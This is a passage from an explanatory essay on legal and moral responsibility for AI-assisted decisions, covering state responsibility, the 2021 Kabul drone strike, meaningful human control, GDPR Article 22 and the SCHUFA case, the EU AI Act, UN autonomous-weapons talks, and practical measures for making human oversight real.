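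State responsibility does not depend on any individual's guilt. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a state is responsible for all acts of the members of its armed forces. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but customary international law contains the same basic rule. To hold a state responsible, a court has to find that it broke an obligation, such as the duty to take feasible precautions, but not which officer or contractor was at fault. Bo argues, for example, that if planners had used an AI platform, failing to set it up to check the age of its data would itself violate that duty. State responsibility is hard to enforce because international courts usually need a state's consent to hear a case against it. A state can therefore be responsible without ever having to pay compensation.

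Strict liability does something similar for private harm. The owner of a tiger must usually pay if it escapes and bites someone, however good the cage was. The victim has to prove that the tiger caused the injury, but not that the owner was careless. If a legislature applied the same rule to the operators of certain AI systems, a victim would not need to understand the software or find the careless engineer. She would still have to prove that the system caused her injury, so missing records could defeat her claim. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that rich companies may treat such payments as a cost of doing business. Strict liability would also do little for the families in Minab, because the US law that allows injury claims against the government excludes claims arising from wartime combat or from harm suffered in a foreign country.

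### The Kabul strike of 2021

Many people assume that responsibility was easier to establish before AI. Nicholas Carroll, for example, argues in The Forge, an Australian defense publication, that AI makes it harder to trace a military action to a person or group, which is usually possible in traditional operations.

A US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 is a useful comparison because there is no public account of AI choosing the target. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and many Afghans at the city's airport. An American team followed a white Toyota for about eight hours, believing that the driver was preparing another attack, then destroyed the car. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organization. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, including seven children.

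General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, at first called the strike righteous. The Pentagon admitted its mistake on 17 September, after journalists had investigated. In November, Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reported that he had found errors in carrying out the strike, confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication, but no violation of the law. Video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the strike, though Said thought this was easy to miss at the time. In December, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted the advice of two senior commanders, and the military disciplined nobody.

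So a strike can end without consequences for any individual even when the team is known, there are hours of video and no AI use was reported. If Carroll means that someone usually faced consequences in the past, his assumption is too generous. It is more plausible if he means that investigators could find out what people had done. About nine weeks after the strike, Said explained how the team had misread what it saw. For the 2024 strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in Iraq, the military could not say whether AI had played a part. Said's investigation is only one case, so it can't show how often investigations succeeded before AI.

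### Three conclusions that are easy to confuse

When an inquiry ends and nobody faces consequences, outsiders may not be able to tell whether nobody was responsible, somebody was but investigators can't prove who, or somebody was and no institution acted.

Suppose investigators are certain that exactly one of four officials deleted a warning, but the evidence points equally to each of them. The probability that any particular official did it is 25%, so a civil court that requires a probability above 50% will find against none of them. Someone who reads only the four judgments might think that nobody was responsible for the deletion. Courts have occasionally made exceptions. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward a third, and nobody could tell whose shot had hit him in the eye. The Supreme Court of California held both liable because neither could prove that the shot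 was not his. But both hunters had been careless, whereas three of the four officials had done nothing wrong.

Whether investigators can prove responsibility also depends on where they have to prove it. For example, the admissions that helped establish corruption in the Robodebt affair were of no use to prosecutors.

The claim that nobody was responsible needs more evidence than people often demand. An investigator has to rule out a careless choice by anyone in the chain, including people who bought or tested the system years earlier. If the records no longer exist, she can only say that she doesn't know whether anyone was responsible.

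People disagree about whether anyone was to blame for the Kabul strike. Said called it an honest mistake, which would make it a tragic accident. But if the team took less care than people should before firing a missile into a residential neighborhood, somebody was to blame and the military chose not to act. The military decided for itself which was true, and much of Said's report is secret, so outsiders can't properly check its answer.

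## Rules and designs meant to keep the human cause visible

Good evidence of who made a decision is easier to arrange before a system goes into use than to recover afterward. Several laws, treaty drafts and design methods try to arrange it in advance, and many of them rely on some version of meaningful human control, the standard of real, informed human influence.

### Tracking and tracing

The phrase became popular in debates about autonomous weapons before anyone had worked out exactly what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to supply a definition. They began with a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone under the influence of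 a powerful drug fails the first requirement, and a victim of brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied the theory to people and machines working together, which gave them two necessary conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or uses the system is in a position to understand what it can do, and to understand that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects.

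Tracking concerns what the system would do in other circumstances, so good past results do not prove it. In one of their examples, a program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. An engineer could similarly test the program that scored the warehouse, using pictures of known grain stores and known ammunition depots, with and without covered trucks outside. If the scores depend on the trucks rather than the type of building, the program fails the test, even if it was right about nearly every building last year. She would also need to check that it responds to people's reasons. If the commander orders his staff to spare food stores, the list of targets should change.

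The result can depend on whose reasons she tests. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes reasons close to an action, such as an intention to brake now, from more distant ones, and points out that a system can track the first perfectly while failing to track the second. The targeting program might find depots exactly as the analyst wants while undermining the commander's aim of keeping the district peaceful. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) adds that reasons sometimes don't favor any single option. If two job applicants are equally good in different ways, there is no correct ranking to test the program against. If the program puts one of them first anyway, the manager may not see that there was a choice to make.

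Kozlovski, discussing the Uber crash in Tempe, says that a company can't satisfy the tracing condition by arbitrarily naming the safety driver as the responsible person. The driver would also need suitable training and a practical way to act on the responsibility. Kozlovski notes that the theory is deliberately unspecific about how much the person has to understand. It might be enough to know how the system usually behaves, or the person might need expert knowledge of how it works inside. If knowing its usual behavior is enough, an examiner could test the responsible person before the system goes into use by asking them to predict which of 40 sample cases it will get wrong, then comparing the predictions with the results.

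Asking people how much control they feel they have is less reliable. Participants in Faas and colleagues' drone experiment could feel responsible for a crash they had no way to prevent. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) sensibly combines questionnaires with measurements of what drivers do in partially automated cars.

The same person must meet both parts of the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' concern, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets both parts, so there is arguably a responsibility gap. Minab may have been a similar case, with Palantir in the programmers' position and some of Central Command's staff in the commanders'. But any senior officers who bypassed warnings at least knew that the data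 was old.

A system can meet both conditions and still do terrible things. In another of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's examples, a commander knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war because she wants the military advantage. They argue that the weapon is under meaningful human control and she is clearly culpable. Meaningful human control also doesn't guarantee that outsiders can find the responsible person, since a secret program could meet both conditions.

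Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also think that users have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do their job, and that designers have a duty to make this check possible. The military lawyer who gets 80 nominations an hour can do little once they start to arrive, but if she knew about the workload the day before, she could have objected then. An investigator can ask whether she objected and whether anyone listened.

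### What the laws require

Laws mostly regulate how much a person has to do, without a theory of control behind them.

| Rule | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | With some exceptions, no significant decision about a person "based solely on automated processing" | How much human involvement is enough |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Safeguards for significant decisions that involve no "meaningful human involvement" | What counts as meaningful |
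| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | High-risk systems that people can understand, override and stop | How much time the overseer gets for each case |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Weapons that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | What is appropriate, and how to treat software that only recommends |

Because Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organization could try to avoid it by having an employee click "approve". Under guidelines from European data-protection regulators, a token gesture doesn't count, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

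A harder problem arises when one company calculates a score and another makes the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case, a woman was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held. It told her the score and outlined its methods, but refused to say what went into the score or how it weighted each item, citing trade secrecy. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions. The German court hearing her case worried about a gap in the law, because SCHUFA would not have to explain a decision it hadn't made, and the lender didn't have the information to explain the score.

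The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap. Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)* lists three conditions for Article 22 to apply: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. According to the law firm Michalsons, the court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) reports that the court relied on the German court's statement that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The ruling makes it harder for a company like SCHUFA to shift responsibility to the lenders that use its scores, because it can owe an explanation even when a lender issues the refusal.

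In the SCHUFA case, the lender's habit of following the score was enough, because the applicant needs an explanation of the score however carefully anyone reviews it. But that habit, like an override rate, would prove little about whether a loan officer's review was real.

EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, criticized a European Commission proposal to weaken Article 22 by moving it away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed signs that member states had dropped this change. The member states agreed on a negotiating position in October 2026, but talks with the European Parliament can't begin until the Parliament has one too, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing Article 22 therefore still applies.

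The British law replaces the test of whether anyone was involved in a decision with a better one, whether the involvement was meaningful. It gives little guidance on what counts as meaningful, except that people must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using software to evaluate someone's characteristics. Ministers can also make regulations that declare certain kinds of involvement meaningful or not. The law allows fully automated decisions in more cases than EU law does, as long as the organization provides safeguards such as a chance to contest the result. A British company therefore often doesn't need a human reviewer, so it has less reason to add a token one.

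Among other things, Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can stay aware of automation bias. Another article requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties do not apply yet. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) describes the agreement that postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU adopted that agreement on 29 June 2026, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The Act excludes military systems.

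If a doctor in Europe signed 50 insurance denials in ten seconds, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did, her signatures should not count as human involvement under the GDPR guidelines and the British test. The company that built the software might still have complied with Article 14, because she could have opened each file and overridden the result. The insurer would be at fault for giving her no time to do so.

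Directive 3000.09 is the vaguest of the four rules, and the vagueness is deliberate. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the United States explained that no fixed level of human judgment suits every situation, and that judgment over the use of force does not require manual control of the weapon. This is partly reasonable, since the crew of a Patriot battery can't approve every interception in a missile attack. But a commander accused of exercising too little judgment can always say that the level was appropriate. The White House ordered an update in June 2026, which may change the wording.

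### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. An expert group spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement. Its *Rolling Text* (2025) would bar states from acquiring autonomous weapons that cannot be used in line with the laws of war, except in small numbers for training and countermeasures. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

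Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed a paragraph in the draft saying that nobody can transfer responsibility and accountability to machines, but argued that this means little without meaningful human control. Before the group met in March, some participants complained that agreed wording on predictability, reliability and traceability had disappeared from the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. Without traceability, a rule that humans remain responsible would be hard to enforce, because investigators might not be able to identify the people responsible.

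Support for negotiations grew during the March meeting from just over 40 states to more than 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organization. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN transcript. Late in the process, the wording changed to "control and human judgment", so "human" no longer clearly describes the control. Greece preferred the old version but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control, another UN transcript shows. Turkey said that the phrase sets no new standard beyond existing humanitarian law, according to a third UN transcript. If most states agree, the phrase will add little to what armies already have to do.

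The CCW's review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. States gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty, noting that 163 of them had called for negotiations on an instrument in a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The CCW works by consensus, so any one of the three could block such rules. Russia's procedural objections also forced the cancellation of several formal meetings that week, according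 to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

Even a binding treaty might not have covered the Minab strike. The talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, but at Minab, as far as anyone knows, a person approved a target that software had recommended.

### Six practical measures

Six measures could make the human causes of automated decisions easier to see. Organizations can adopt them without waiting for a treaty, and most need no new technology.

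| Measure | Condition it mainly restores | Cost | How it can become a formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named owner for each judgment | Identification | Someone has to divide up the work and keep the list current. | The organization names whoever is on duty. |
| A reason recorded before the recommendation is seen | Understanding and demonstrable influence | Reviewers have to judge each case without the software's help. | Reviewers paste in stock phrases. |
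| A minimum review time | Opportunity | The organization needs more reviewers, or people wait longer. | Reviewers leave the file open and do something else. |
| Planted errors | Demonstrable influence, over many decisions | Reviewers handle extra cases, and a fake one may escape. | The fakes are so crude that reviewers recognize them. |
| Records of data and model use | Identification and demonstrable influence | Storage, and risks to privacy and security | Nobody outside the organization can read them. |
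| Liability for the deploying organization | None directly, but it gives a reason to restore all four | Higher prices, or fewer useful systems | Insurance and contracts pass the cost to others. |

Naming a single owner for the warehouse strike would not help much, because the strike depended on several judgments. Different people should own the decision that the data is recent enough, the score at which buildings appear on the screen, and the identification of this building as a depot. Someone should also own the rule that sends a refused target to a second officer. *Meaningful human control* (2021) recommends that a person's responsibility match their ability and authority to control the system. An owner without that authority is a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for something they could not control.

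Having reviewers record a reason before they see the software's score helps show whether the score changed their minds. If the analyst writes "probably a grain store", sees the score of 94 and then nominates the warehouse, an investigator can ask what persuaded her. If she had already written "ammunition depot", the score probably made no difference to her judgment of the building. But she sees only buildings with high scores, so she knows the score is high before she opens the file. Her headquarters would have to mix in some low-scoring buildings to hide this. Writing a reason first could also make decisions worse. People in Douer and Meyer's experiment already relied too much on their own judgment when the task was hard, and an opinion is probably harder to give up after writing it down.

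A minimum review time works only if there are enough reviewers. If four reviewers work eight hours a day and must spend at least five minutes on each case, they can handle at most 384 cases a day. If 600 arrive, the backlog grows by 216 a day, and managers will soon want to drop the rule. Keeping up would take seven reviewers working without breaks. An insurer could reduce the staffing cost by applying the minimum only to denials, since few patients complain about being paid too quickly.

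Planted errors are cases with a known wrong recommendation that an examiner mixes in with real cases. Airports test X-ray screeners this way, using software that sometimes adds a picture of a weapon to an image of a harmless bag. The method can distinguish reviewers A and B, who had the same override rate even though A's overrides were all correct and B's were random. A caught 10 of the program's 50 real errors, so she should catch about 10 of 50 planted errors if they are equally hard to spot. B should catch one at most. A reviewer like A would catch at least three of the 50 more than 99% of the time, while a reviewer like B would do so only about 1% of the time.

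The examiner also has to look at how reviewers treat ordinary cases. Suppose reviewer C overrides one recommendation in five at random.

| Reviewer | Real recommendations overridden, out of 1,000 | Planted errors caught, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 0.5 on average |
| C | about 200 | 10 on average |

C does as well as A on the planted errors but also overturns about 190 correct recommendations. A's result is not very good either, since she misses four out of five errors. Her employer should find out whether she lacks time, information or skill before relying on her as a safeguard.

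Planted errors have to resemble the mistakes a system already makes, so they won't include new kinds of mistakes. They can also be dangerous. A fake benefits claim is easy to withdraw, but a headquarters that plants a false target must be certain that no aircraft will attack it.

Useful records include the model version, the data it used, what the reviewer saw and did, and how long they had the file open. With these, an investigator can change one input and run the decision again, or at least establish that software played a part, which the US military could not do for the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. The AI Act will require organizations to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. That may be too short, because Nick van Terheyden waited seven months for an independent reviewer to read his medical record.

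Records are of little use to outsiders if the organization can alter or withhold them. The organization could partly address this by giving a court or inspector a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log, a short code computed from the log that would no longer match if anyone changed it. The fingerprint reveals nothing about secret targets or patients, but a later inquiry could use it to check that the log hasn't been changed. Someone would still need the power to demand the log itself.

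An organization's liability has to be large enough to change its behavior. When Cigna added a nerve test to its list, it expected to save about $135 per denial and expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Even if every denial were wrong and every appeal succeeded, an insurer that only had to pay the original bill would keep 95% of the savings. To remove the profit, it would have to pay about 20 times the bill, or $2,700, for each successful appeal. A cheaper alternative might be for a regulator to check a random sample of denials and order the insurer to correct all similar ones.

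### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks that requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 oversight policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He cites research suggesting that people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them, such as spotting a program's mistakes and overriding only those. He also argues that a policy can make a flawed system look safe and so legitimize software that an agency should not use at all. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the official who was supposed to catch it.

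Several of the cases support Green's criticism. Cigna's health plans promised a decision by a medical director, and the Israeli military defended its use of Lavender by citing its analysts' duties. Neither statement shows that the reviewers could find mistakes. But reviewers don't always fail, so his criticism is strongest when nobody has tested them.

Green wants the burden of proof to fall on agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and a democratically accountable body would have to approve it. Planted errors could supply some of the evidence that oversight works.

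The weakness of this plan is that institutions can rubber-stamp decisions too. A committee of elected ministers approved Robodebt without learning of its legal problem. Under Green's requirement of public review, a welfare lawyer outside the government might have noticed it. That requirement would be much harder to apply to secret military software.

The law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price share some of Green's doubts but respond differently. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), they argue that lawmakers often add a person to an automated process without saying what the person is for. They list nine possible roles, including correcting errors, keeping a service running when the software fails, giving reasons for a decision, protecting the dignity of the people affected, and taking responsibility. A person may also be there only to slow the process down or to preserve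 a human job.

These roles can conflict, and each needs a different design. Someone who corrects errors needs independent information and enough time, while someone who takes responsibility needs the authority to refuse. A person who is there to slow things down may not need much expertise, but will get in the way in an emergency, when a backup has to act quickly. Crootof, Kaminski and Price therefore want lawmakers to first choose the person's purpose, then regulate the whole system of people and machines so that the person can serve it.

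Their advice is more useful to someone writing a law than to a claimant whose reviewer has no time, but it makes failures easier to prove. If US state laws require a doctor's review in order to catch wrong denials, a state could require insurers to measure how many their doctors catch. If the review is meant to give patients an explanation, the state could require the doctor who signed the letter to answer the patient's questions, which would be difficult for a doctor who had never opened the file.
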